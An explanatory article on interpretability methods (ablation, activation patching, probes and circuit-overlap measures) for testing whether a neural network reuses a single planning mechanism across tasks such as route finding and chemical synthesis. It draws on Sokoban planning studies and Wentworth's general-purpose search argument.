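# Testing whether a neural network reuses one planning mechanism across unrelated tasks

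## What it means for a network to reuse one planner

A neural network that learns many tasks may learn to plan in more than one of them. For example, the same network might find routes on a map and work out how to make materials. In the first task, it is given the roads between towns, a start and a destination, and it lists the roads to follow. In the second, it is given a set of known reactions, a raw material and a product, and it lists the steps that turn one into the other. Both tasks have a set of states (towns or materials), a set of permitted moves between them (roads or reactions), a start and an end. The network may handle both with one mechanism, which receives a town as its goal in one case and a material in the other, or it may have learned a separate mechanism for each task. Correct answers do not show which arrangement the network uses, because either would produce them.

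A planner is the part of a network that picks an action or output by working out what leads to a goal. We can write it as a function P(s, g, M) that takes a start s, a goal g and the permitted moves M, and returns a plan. A network reuses one planner across two tasks if the same parts of the network compute P in both, and only s, g and M differ. Because this is a claim about the network's internals, testing it requires a way to examine them.

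### Components, circuits and interventions

Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, divide a network into components they can intervene on separately. Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at each position. Heads and blocks read from a shared vector, the residual stream, and add their outputs back to it. Researchers can also divide the network more finely, into the individual neurons of the MLP blocks or into learned features, which an auxiliary network extracts by rewriting the activations as a small number of active units. The choice greatly changes the scale of the problem. The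 models examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that causes the network's behaviour on a task. For route finding, it might include attention heads that pick out the destination's name, MLP blocks that store what the network has learned about roads, and late heads that make the name of the next town a more likely output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit operationally as a sparse part of the network that recovers a substantial fraction of the full network's performance on the task. Different search methods may therefore find different circuits for the same behaviour.

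Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) to zero or to its average over many inputs. If route finding then collapses, it depended on that component. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, used ablation on a simpler kind of task. They gave the language model Llama-70B a list of items and an instruction such as to find the fruit. They then restricted 79 attention heads, fewer than 2 per cent of the total, so that at the last position of the prompt these heads could take information only from the marker that opens the text. On prompts that the intact model always answered correctly, accuracy fell to 22.5 per cent. When they did the same to randomly chosen heads, it fell only to 99.6 per cent. This comparison is needed because removing any part of a network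 reduces its capacity somewhat.

Activation patching overwrites some activations during a run with activations saved from an earlier run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). The earlier run is the donor run, and the run being changed is the recipient run. In the experiment by Sen Sharma and colleagues, the model was told to find the fruit in one list in the donor run and the vehicle in another list in the recipient run. The second list also contained a fruit. They copied only the query states of the selected heads, which are the vectors that determine what a head reads from the earlier text. Although the written instruction was still to find a vehicle, the model now preferred the fruit in the second list in about 86 per cent of cases.

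Here one mechanism works with different targets. The same heads also picked out people by profession (84 per cent) and, less reliably, by nationality (50 per cent), but they almost always failed to find a word that rhymes with another (4 per cent). So the mechanism generalises across conditions that concern meaning, but not beyond them. Filtering a list is not planning, because it doesn't chain one step to the next.

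### General-purpose search

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), described such a mechanism for planning in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). He defined general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It doesn't need to solve every possible problem. It also doesn't need to list whole plans and throw out the bad ones, which is how many of his readers had pictured search. For example, someone planning a trip to the shops starts with the tightest constraint, a free hour in the diary, and then picks a shop.

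A route finder has two properties that Wentworth stressed. It is retargetable, which means the destination can change while the algorithm stays the same. It can also call itself on subproblems. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it may look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. In the notation above, P(Los Angeles, Seattle, M) uses P(Los Angeles, Sacramento, M). The material task has the same form, with an intermediate compound in place of Sacramento.

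Wentworth's main argument for why training would produce a reusable planner is about compactness. The fewer parameters a network needs for a given behaviour, the more of its remaining parameters can vary without harm. A compact solution fills a larger volume of parameter space, so training is more likely to land on it. If the training problems are varied, one general planner will be more compact than many specialised ones. Recursion adds to the advantage, because a search process that accepts any goal can also solve all of its own subproblems.

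Efficient search needs heuristics (shortcuts that indicate where to look first). Wentworth argued that heuristics tend to depend on the environment and much less on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a useful guide between almost any two towns. One can derive such a heuristic mechanically by solving a maze as if it had no walls and using the length of that solution to estimate the length of the real one. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, among others, doubted that heuristics would be so independent of the goal.

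Ivan Vendrov also disputed the argument from compactness in a reply to Wentworth's post. He pointed out that common training methods favour small weights, which is different from favouring short descriptions. He added that if networks held compact solutions, it should be possible to compress a model such as GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance fell off sharply after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that the two kinds of simplicity might turn out to be nearly equivalent, and the exchange ended without a resolution. Vendrov's other point is more relevant to reuse. Recursion favours a single search process only in a network that can run the same part again. A transformer passes each token through a fixed series of layers, each with its own weights, so it needs another version of an operation in a later layer to repeat it within one pass. This is a reason to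 expect copies of a planner even where a single planner would be more economical.

The question matters in practice because of retargeting, which means changing what a network pursues by editing its internals rather than its instructions. Wentworth proposed this as a route to safe systems in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Developers would find the network's internal concept for the goal they want it to pursue, find its search process, and set that concept as the search process's input. If this worked, they would no longer have to hope that training had instilled the intended goal, although they would still have to choose a good one.

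The proposal assumes that there is a search process to retarget. If the network has one shared planner with a goal input (a place that holds its goal), a single edit could redirect both its routes and its work with materials. If it has a separate planner for each task, the same edit would redirect the routes but not the work with materials, and a developer who tested only on maps might not notice. Even with a shared planner, the edit is not simple. Wentworth explained in the comments that the aim is to change only the outermost call, so that the planner can still set subgoals. Forcing the final goal into every call would severely disrupt this recursion.

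### Five possibilities

Suppose now that the network does well on both maps and materials. At least five arrangements are compatible with that.

The network may have a shared planner, meaning one set of components that does the same planning computation in both tasks. Wentworth's argument favours this arrangement. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a network that searches for paths between boxes and targets in the puzzle game Sokoban. Such evidence of a planner in one task does not by itself show whether the network uses that planner in a second task.

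A network may have copied planners, which are separate sets of components that run the same algorithm, one set for each task. The closest parallel comes from models that accept both images and text. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested three such models on five tasks, such as counting objects, each in a written and a pictorial version. On average, the circuits for the two versions shared only 18 per cent of their components. The researchers then replaced some components of one version's circuit with those the other version relied on. Performance stayed similar when they swapped the components that process the question or produce the answer, but dropped sharply when they swapped those that process the picture or its written equivalent. The circuits are therefore partly duplicates, and they differ mainly where the inputs differ.

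The same components may also do different computations in each task, which is easier to mistake for reuse of one planner. Attention heads often perform several functions. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, one head both copies digits and helps to predict the strings of random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that ablating this head damaged each behaviour more than ablating any other head in its layer, and estimates that about 90 per cent of the model's heads do at least two different tasks. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes another such head, which after the words "the First Limited Corporation" may promote either "Second" or the acronym "FLC". A head that helps plan a route might likewise do something unrelated when the network works with materials.

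Circuits for different tasks can also overlap because they share support machinery. Every task requires the network to read the prompt and produce an answer in the right form, so the components that do this will turn up in every circuit, even though they do no planning. Two tasks can share these components and still have separate planners, which may not even use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani looked for the components that the circuits of six tasks, from addition to school science questions, had in common in the model Llama-3.2-3B. They found 17, of which 14 were MLP blocks. One of the other three, all attention heads, mostly read the marker at the beginning of the text. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared grammatical tasks with tasks that draw on other abilities and likewise found that shared MLP blocks were the main source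 of overlap, though not the only one. As for the planners themselves, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, report various planning mechanisms in the Qwen-3 language models.

Finally, the network may have no planner, only learned rules of thumb. It might head for the town that lies roughly in the right direction, or name the intermediate material that usually appears next to the product in its training data. A network may not work step by step even when a task seems to require it. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models short texts in which someone puts objects into boxes, moves them and takes them out, and then asked what one box contained. A person would do this by keeping a running record. In CodeLlama-13B, simple classifiers trained on the activations at the end of the prompt could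 tell with nearly 90 per cent accuracy whether an object was in the box in question, but accuracy stayed below 30 per cent when they had to locate the mentioned objects across all the boxes. The model had kept no full record, and gathered the relevant mentions in parallel once the question specified the box. It handled removals crudely, with a tag that suppresses the removed object everywhere in the text. The researchers used this finding to predict specific mistakes, which the models then made.

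A network can combine these arrangements. Copies of a planner will usually share some supporting components, and a network may plan short routes by rule of thumb and long ones by search.

### What each possibility predicts

Researchers can test for a shared planner in four ways. They can compare the circuits for the two tasks, ablate the components that appear in both, patch activations from a run on one task into a run on the other, or use model diffing. Model diffing compares the weights or internal features of two related models, such as one network before and after further training. Here, researchers might train the network to head for the nearest harbour instead of a named town, then look at which components changed.

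Most of these tests also need a control task that has the same wording and answer format as a planning task but that the network can solve without planning. For route finding, an example is a question about which towns have a direct road to the destination. Components that matter as much for the control task as for route finding are probably support machinery rather than part of a planner.

The table lists the results expected from each arrangement in its pure form, derived from the definitions rather than measured.

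| Arrangement | Circuit overlap | Ablation | Cross-task patching | Model diffing after training on a new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared planner | High, even without the components that control tasks also need | Loss of the common components hurts planning in both tasks and largely spares control tasks | A goal or intermediate step from one task redirects the plan in the other | Change at the goal input, little change in the planner |
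| Copied planners | Low among the components that plan | Loss of one planner hurts one task | Little effect in the same components; possible effect in the matching components of the other planner | Change in or near one planner, none in the other |
| Same components, different computations | High for heads and blocks, lower for neurons or features | Loss of the common components hurts both tasks and may spare control tasks | Little effect, or a meaningless output | Change inside the common components, with possible damage to the other task |
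| Shared support machinery, task-specific planners | High at first, low without the components that control tasks also need | Loss of the common components hurts both tasks and control tasks too | Answer format may carry over; goals and intermediate steps do not | Change in or near one task's planner, little change in the support machinery |
| No planner, only rules of thumb | Anywhere from low to high | Uneven losses, on some problems and not on others | Single associations may carry over, but no valid plan for an unfamiliar goal | Scattered changes, little gain on goals outside the new training data |

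None of the four tests separates all five arrangements, and real experiments blur even the differences that the table shows.

A shared planner would produce high overlap between circuits, but so would components that do a different job in each task. Li and Subramani object that studies like *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), an early demonstration of reuse, did not check whether the shared components are simply ones that every task needs. Low overlap is similarly unreliable evidence for separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models on a simple copying task, varying only how common the words in the prompt were. The circuits looked different for rare and frequent words. Yet in every model but the smallest, a core found in most of that model's circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance, and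 the researchers found no reliable sign that the computations differed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this: when two largely separate sets of connections make matching contributions to the output, each can account for the whole task.

Even within a single model, heads that overlap less between two tasks can be more interchangeable. Tang and colleagues compared the heads that handle objects already in a box with those that handle objects put there later. The two sets overlapped most among the late heads that promote the final answer. They overlapped little among the early heads that tie an object to its box, yet these early heads were the most interchangeable.

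Ablation has a similar weakness. If removing a head ruins both route finding and the work with materials, the head may belong to a shared planner, or it may do two unrelated jobs, like the head in GPT-2 small that copies digits. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes the general point that ablation can show that a head is important without showing what it does. A small drop in performance is also ambiguous, because the network may have a second way of doing the same thing. In the list experiments of Sen Sharma and colleagues, the model relied on the filter heads when the question came after the list, but when the question came first, it mostly marked each matching item as it went through the list instead.

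Cross-task patching comes closest to a direct test of a shared planner, because it tests whether an activation from one task means the same thing in the other. But a successful patch can be ambiguous. If both tasks have yes/no answers, and an activation from the route task flips the answer in the material task, the activation may have carried a step of the plan or only the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges that its own comparison of two yes/no tasks could not separate shared reasoning from shared answer processing.

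Failed patches are even harder to interpret. A patch into the same components should have little effect if the network has separate copies of a planner, uses those components for unrelated computations, or has no planner at all. But a patch sometimes has little effect even when both tasks share a mechanism. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that largely the same heads picked the first matching item in a list and the last, but the query states from these tasks transferred poorly to other tasks, possibly because they mixed the matching condition with task-specific information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists other reasons a patch may fail: the copied value may not fit its new context, redundant circuits may compensate, or the behaviour may depend on a pattern spread over many activations.

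Model diffing avoids the problem of incompatible contexts because it compares the same component in two versions of the network. However, if training on harbours changes a few components that only the route task uses, the result is equally consistent with copied planners and with task-specific planners that share support machinery. These arrangements differ in whether the route and materials planners carry out the same algorithm, which a list of changed weights in one planner doesn't show.

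## Choosing the tasks and showing that the network plans in each

A test for a shared planner assumes that the network plans in both tasks. If it finds routes by search but chooses reactions by rule of thumb, the two circuits would overlap little. That could look like evidence that the network has a separate copy of the planner for each task, even though it doesn't plan when choosing reactions.

A network can perform a task well without planning. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) describes small GPT-2 models trained to navigate grids. A model trained on random walks developed a map-like coordinate system. Models trained to produce shortest paths, a task that seems to call for planning, instead learned a method that relied on the directions in the prompt at every layer. Researchers therefore need to show planning in each task separately before they ask about reuse.

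### A model demonstration in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues showed that a network plans in one task, the game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid with walls. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million moves, then solved 97.3 per cent of new levels. Its designers had given it no search procedure and no explicit model of what its moves would do. Its memory has three layers, each laid out like the board with 32 numbers per square. The network updates these layers three times before every move.

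Bush and colleagues set three requirements for planning. The network must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions, and evaluate them by predicting their consequences. The plans must also influence the network's actions.

They looked for plans by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that the event would never happen. A probe that uses only one square's activations has just 160 parameters, so it has little capacity to compute a plan itself.

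The researchers also trained baseline probes on the raw board, because some future moves may be easy to guess from the position. They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect probe. In the network's second layer, the single-square probes for box pushes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. The baseline scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. This comparison somewhat favors the probes trained on activations, because the network's activations at one square can carry information from the whole board, while the baseline's input is only what is on that square. When both kinds of probe could read a three-by-three patch, the baseline rose to about 0.41, while the probes on the activations scored 0.93 or more.

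The researchers also tested whether the network represents its plan as an ordered list of its next actions. Probes for the action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than their baseline, although they had 64 times as many parameters. The network apparently stores its plan by square and not by time step. If a probe fails in a second task, the researchers could likewise have looked for the plan in the wrong form.

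For evaluation, they followed the decoded plan from one update to the next. In one level, the plan first sent a box down a corridor by a short route that would have cut the player off from another box, then switched to a longer route after a few updates. In other levels, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. These are selected examples from hand-designed levels, so they are weaker evidence than the probe scores. In a more systematic experiment, they made the network stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra updates. Over these updates, the decoded plan became a better predictor of what the network went on to do. A search process would produce this improvement, but local rules that gradually spread information across the board might too.

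To test whether the plans influence behaviour, the researchers edited them. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without edits, the network used the short route. They then added the probe's learned vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the network solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates for these edits and for edits using random vectors of similar size.

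| Layer edited | Player's route: probe vectors | Player's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors sometimes worked, and their success varied widely between sets, so the difference for boxes in layer 1 is the least convincing. A further experiment makes it harder to attribute the results to general disruption. In another 200 levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor, and the network solved none of them without extra time. Adding the right step to its plan let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

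When the researchers left out the "never" edits, success fell much more for the player's route than for the box's. They suggest that the network plans the two kinds of route by different mechanisms, in which case it may use more than one planner even within a single game.

The study doesn't show one network planning in two domains. Its appendices report similar results for three other networks, but all three play Sokoban. The only other environment is Mini PacMan, a maze game, for which the researchers trained a separate network. The probe for the player's movements that had worked in Sokoban found little in this network. Probes limited to the next 16 steps did better, but the researchers were unsure exactly what the network represented, and they reported no steering experiments. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise describes the Sokoban study, and similar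 work on a chess network, as task-specific.

### Looking for plans in a language model

Researchers studying a language model have no board on which to look for its plan, and the model's text is often predictable for reasons unrelated to planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict the later terms of 0, 2, 4, 6 even though producing them takes no planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore distinguishes representations that are merely compatible with planning, which a probe can detect, from places in the network that causally affect the output, which researchers must identify by activation patching.

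A flexible probe may also learn the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on arbitrary labels that the network has no reason to represent. The real probe's lead over this control probe is its selectivity. (Their "control tasks" are sets of labels for a probe, unlike the control tasks discussed here, which are problems for the network.)

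The arbitrary labels have to preserve any shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning would succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states from the same position. The real probes still outscored the controls by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For route finding, researchers could shuffle the label "passes through this town" among problems with the same start and number of steps.

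A probe can also mislead if it decodes a plan one action at a time and receives its own earlier predictions as input. After predicting two moves east, it may predict a third without using any information from the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) avoids this with a decoder that predicts all the actions at once. With four possible actions, random guessing gets the first N right with probability 0.25 to the power N, which gives a baseline for plans of any length.

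### Two tasks on one graph

In the route task (task M), each prompt gives a language model a list of one-way roads. In the materials task (task W), each prompt gives it a list of reactions. This version of the tasks is invented, and no one has run the experiments on it. Both tasks use the same graphs, with towns or materials as the nodes and roads or reactions as the links. The simplest graph has two branches.

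| Place in the graph | Task M | Task W |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Arn | ostrel |
| Left branch, first node | Bram | pellin |
| Left branch, second node | Dell | quarrin |
| Left branch, end | Fenn | rastite |
| Right branch, first node | Colm | sullane |
| Right branch, second node | Esk | torvin |
| Right branch, end | Garth | umbrel |

In task M, the model answers with the name of the next town. In task W, each reaction has a random number, and the model answers with the number of the reaction to run first. From Arn, the correct answer is Bram if the destination is Fenn, and Colm if it is Garth. From ostrel, the correct answer is the number of the reaction that makes pellin if the goal is rastite, and of the one that makes sullane if the goal is umbrel. The model has to give this first move without first writing out its reasoning. Otherwise it could search in writing, and its later moves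 could build on what it had already written.

In the control task for each, the network has to report one stated link, such as the town the road from Bram leads to or the number of the reaction that uses pellin.

Using different words and answer formats reduces the support machinery that the tasks share. If both answers were town names, for example, late heads that promote town names would appear in both circuits. But changing the words will not remove all of it. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) studied 11 models on relationships in 14 settings, including family trees, age comparisons and biological interactions. In one experiment, the text stated that Alice has a daughter Beth, who has a daughter Carol. They replaced the activations at Beth's first mention with those for Eve, the middle member of another family. The model then treated Eve as Alice's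 daughter and Carol's mother, so it had represented the family's structure separately from the names. The result was the same in every setting where the model could do the underlying task.

Qin and colleagues also found that models mostly stored the stated relationships as separate links and combined them only when a question required it. A model might therefore use the same components to read roads and reactions but different ones to plan over them. The control task helps separate reading from planning because it involves no choice between paths. A stricter control could ask where two successive roads from Bram lead, which requires the model to join two links but not to choose between paths. Components that matter for M and W but not for this question are better candidates for a planner.

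### Depth and wording

Single-step problems cannot show planning, because the answer is one of the stated links. Researchers should vary the number of links between start and goal, for example from one to six, and add dead ends and alternative routes so that the first move depends on what lies further along. A component of the planner will probably matter more as the path gets longer, while one that only formats the answer should matter about equally at every length.

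The range of lengths also has to stay within what the network can handle. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a Sokoban network whose plan faded after 10 to 15 squares on an enlarged board, so that it failed the level. Beyond such a limit, a test would measure how the network fails. The network should also be about equally accurate on M and W at each length used. Otherwise the same damage may appear to hurt one task more only because the network was already close to failing at it.

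Accuracy can depend heavily on how a graph is written. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments by Fatemi and colleagues in which changing only the text format shifted accuracy by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points. *Lost in Serialization* (2025) compared several formats for the same graphs and found that the small model Qwen-7B did best with JSON, while the larger gpt-oss-120B did about equally well with all but one format. Tasks M and W therefore need several wordings each. Researchers should analyse the wordings separately before averaging them, because a network can use several mechanisms for one task.

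Repeated runs matter for the same reason. In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues criticised the use of anecdotes to support claims about language models' cognitive abilities, and called for multiple tasks, control conditions, repeated runs and statistical tests. In the running example, each run should use new names and a new order of links.

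### Why the graphs should match at first

When both tasks use the same graph, researchers can state exactly what a shared planner should do. Suppose the model is finding a route to Fenn, and some internal state represents the choice of the left branch. Copying that state into a task W problem whose goal is umbrel should change the answer from the reaction that makes sullane to the one that makes pellin. Only that reaction's number would count as a success. If the graphs were unrelated, the left branch in one problem might have no counterpart in the other, so researchers wouldn't know which answer to expect.

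This prediction is informative only if each prompt lists the links in its own random order. If the left branch always came first, the copied state might encode only "use the first link in the list".

A program can write both versions from one graph, which guarantees that they match. *Improving LLMs' Generalized Reasoning Abilities by Graph Problems* (2025) uses a language model to rename the nodes to fit a real-world domain, then uses a second prompt to check that the nodes and links still correspond one to one. This makes the text more natural, but the checking model may make mistakes.

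Changing the names in a planning problem makes no difference to a standard planning program, but it may make the problem very different for a language model. *PlanBench* (2022) included block-stacking problems in which misleading words or random strings replaced the usual names. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems, but only one when "pickup" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast", and none with random names. A language model tested in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) also produced no valid plans for renamed problems, and tended to write actions from the original version.

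These results concern early models, and more recent ones can sometimes see through a disguise. Qin and colleagues found that sufficiently large models still inferred two-step relationships when random three-letter strings replaced the names. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3.1 recognised more than a dozen of 70 logic problems as disguised graph-colouring problems and reasoned about them that way. The disguise remains a useful test, and *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) again compares ordinary block problems with versions that use meaningless names.

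A model could thus treat materials as towns and use its route planner on them. If it did this internally, it would still be reusing one planner, with an added step that translates materials into towns. Researchers would then need to look for the planner after that step, perhaps in later layers than in task M.

### Why different problems must follow

Matching graphs make a test precise, but a component that works for both M and W might only recognise a two-branch graph and follow a rule that suits it. To check this, researchers should give the two tasks graphs of different shapes and sizes, including shapes not used to find the component. A shared planner should still be necessary for both tasks, even though its internal states in one no longer correspond one to one with those in the other.

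Success on such graphs would show only a shared method for finding paths, while Wentworth's general-purpose search is supposed to handle a much wider range of problems. A stronger test would include reactions that need two materials at once, so that a plan has to join two branches. It could also include moves that change which later moves are possible, as pushing a box does in Sokoban. If the same components planned in those tasks too, it would be more plausible to call them a general planner.

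Before comparing M and W, the researchers need to show that both meet the three requirements from the Sokoban study. First, a probe applied at the end of a prompt, before the model answers, should identify intermediate nodes on the route better than probes given the words of the prompt or shuffled labels. Second, if the researchers remove the road from Dell to Fenn and add a longer route through Colm, the decoded plan and the first move should both change. Third, editing the plan directly, without changing the prompt, should change the first move more reliably than adding random vectors of the same size. If W fails these tests, the researchers need another task, or at least a better probe.

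### Calibration on networks with a known answer

Researchers can find out how much overlap to expect from a shared planner by running the tests on networks they have built with a known arrangement of planners. Choosing the tasks well is not enough to determine this.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained transformers to contain known circuits and used these networks to evaluate methods for finding circuits. They first assigned the steps of an algorithm to particular components of the network. They then copied the activation of one of these components from one run into another, and trained the network to give the output that the algorithm would give after the same swap. They introduced a stricter version of this method, which also prevents components outside the circuit from affecting the output. Some of their networks follow programs written with Tracr, a tool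 that turns a program into transformer weights. Others contain larger circuits, including one for working out which person a sentence refers to.

For tasks M and W, researchers could train one network in which the same components choose the first move in both tasks, and another with separate components for each. In both networks, the two tasks would share the components that read the lists and write the answers, and both networks should reach the same accuracy. A third network could use different planning algorithms in the two tasks. The researchers would then apply their tests without knowing which network was which.

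Suppose the circuits for M and W overlapped by 70 per cent in networks with a shared planner and by 55 per cent in networks with copied planners, where the circuits still share a lot of support machinery. An overlap of 60 per cent in a language model would then be little help in deciding which kind of planner it has. If the overlap with copied planners were only 10 per cent, the same result would be much more informative. The researchers should train several networks of each kind, because two networks with the same design may give different results.

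Calibration is less useful for activation patching, because this kind of training rewards the network for responding correctly to swapped activations, so patches at the chosen components are almost guaranteed to work. A fairer check would build some networks differently, for example by letting training on task W change only components that task M does not use. Planners in ordinary networks may also be less neatly separated than planners that researchers build in, so a test that succeeds on the built networks may still fail on a language model. A test that fails even on the built networks is unlikely to be reliable on a language model.

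## Comparing the circuits found for each task

Once researchers have shown that a network plans in both tasks, they can find each task's circuit and measure how much the two overlap. The result depends on how they alter the prompts, how large they allow a circuit to be, and what they compare the overlap with.

### Finding the circuits

The search starts from pairs of prompts. A clean prompt has one correct answer, and a corrupted prompt is changed just enough to have a different one. In task M, the clean prompt might ask for the first town on the way from Arn to Fenn (Bram), and the corrupted prompt for the first town on the way from Arn to Garth (Colm), with the same roads. A measure m compares the network's scores for the two answers, usually as a difference between logits, which are the scores a language model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. Here m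 is the logit of Bram minus the logit of Colm, so it should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that each activation in one run has a counterpart in the other.

Researchers could then patch the connections between components, or edges, one at a time and measure how m changes, but this would be slow because Llama-3.1-8B has roughly a million edges (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026, *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*). Edge attribution patching instead estimates all the effects together from gradients, which measure how much m would change if an activation changed slightly. A gradient taken at a single point can be misleading when the network's response is nonlinear, so a later version of the method, with integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted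 prompt and the clean one.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used this version. For an edge from component i to component j, the score is

s(i→j) ≈ [hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x′)] · (1/T) Σₖ ∇ⱼ m(x′ + (k/T)(x − x′)), for k = 0, 1, …, T − 1

Here x is the clean input and x′ the corrupted one, both as vectors, and T is the number of steps (five in their experiments). The bracket is the difference between the outputs of component i in the two runs, and ∇ⱼ m is the gradient of m at component j. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. Suppose the output of i differs by (2, −1) and the averaged gradient is (0.5, 0.2). The score is then 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, meaning that the clean value on this edge raises m by an estimated 0.8 compared with the corrupted value. Researchers average the scores over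 many pairs of prompts and keep the edges with the largest absolute averages.

The difference between the two prompts determines which components can appear in the circuit. If the roads come before the destination and only the destination changes, all the activations before the destination are identical in both runs. The bracket is then zero for a component that only reads the roads, so that component won't appear in the circuit. To include such components, researchers need a second kind of corrupted prompt, such as one in which the road from Dell leads to Garth and the road from Esk leads to Fenn. They should make the same kinds of change in task W, or the circuits might differ only because the prompts were changed in different ways.

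A threshold then turns the scores into a circuit. Kisako and colleagues tried three: the top 2.5 per cent of edges, the top 5 per cent, and the smallest set that recovered more than 85 per cent of the difference in m between corrupted and clean prompts. A fixed percentage makes every circuit the same size, but it adds unnecessary edges to the circuit of an easy task. A fixed level of performance avoids this, but the circuits then differ in size, which affects any measure of overlap.

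### Counting shared components

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), also known as Jaccard similarity. For circuits with edge sets E_A and E_B,

IoU(A, B) = |E_A ∩ E_B| / |E_A ∪ E_B|

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of edges that appear in both circuits divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have 150 distinct edges in total, so their IoU is 0.33, even though each shares half of its edges with the other. The same formula works for heads or neurons.

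*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* applied this kind of comparison in 2023 to GPT-2 Medium, a model with 384 attention heads. In the first task, the model is given a sentence in which Matthew and Robert had fun at the school and Robert gave a ring to someone, and it has to answer "Matthew". In the second, it is given a list of three coloured objects and has to name the colour of one. The researchers traced each circuit backwards from the output. They patched heads to find which ones affected the answer, then patched heads to find which ones affected those, and so on.

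The name-task circuit had 29 heads and the colour-task circuit had 28. They shared 25 of the 32 distinct heads, an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.78. Of the four heads found only in the name-task circuit, three signal to later heads which name to ignore, and one lowers the score of the name it attends to. The three heads found only in the colour-task circuit identify which object the question is about.

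If we drew one set of a heads and another of b heads at random from N heads, they would share a × b / N heads on average. For these circuits, that is 29 × 28 / 384, or about 2 heads, which gives an IoU of about 0.04. The circuits share 25 heads, which is too many for random selection to explain.

Two circuits can share heads simply because important heads tend to be concentrated in the same layers. In both tasks, the heads that copy the answer into the output sit mostly in the last third of the layers. A stricter baseline therefore draws random sets of heads with the same number in each layer as the real circuits. The expected overlap is then the sum of aₗ × bₗ / nₗ over the layers, where aₗ and bₗ are the numbers of heads the two circuits have in layer l and nₗ is the total number there. If both GPT-2 circuits were spread evenly over only the same 12 of the 24 layers, the expected overlap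 would double to about 4 heads, and with six layers it would be about 8. The observed overlap of 25 is well above both figures, but a smaller one might not be.

For circuits made of edges, the random sets should also match the layers in which the edges begin and end.

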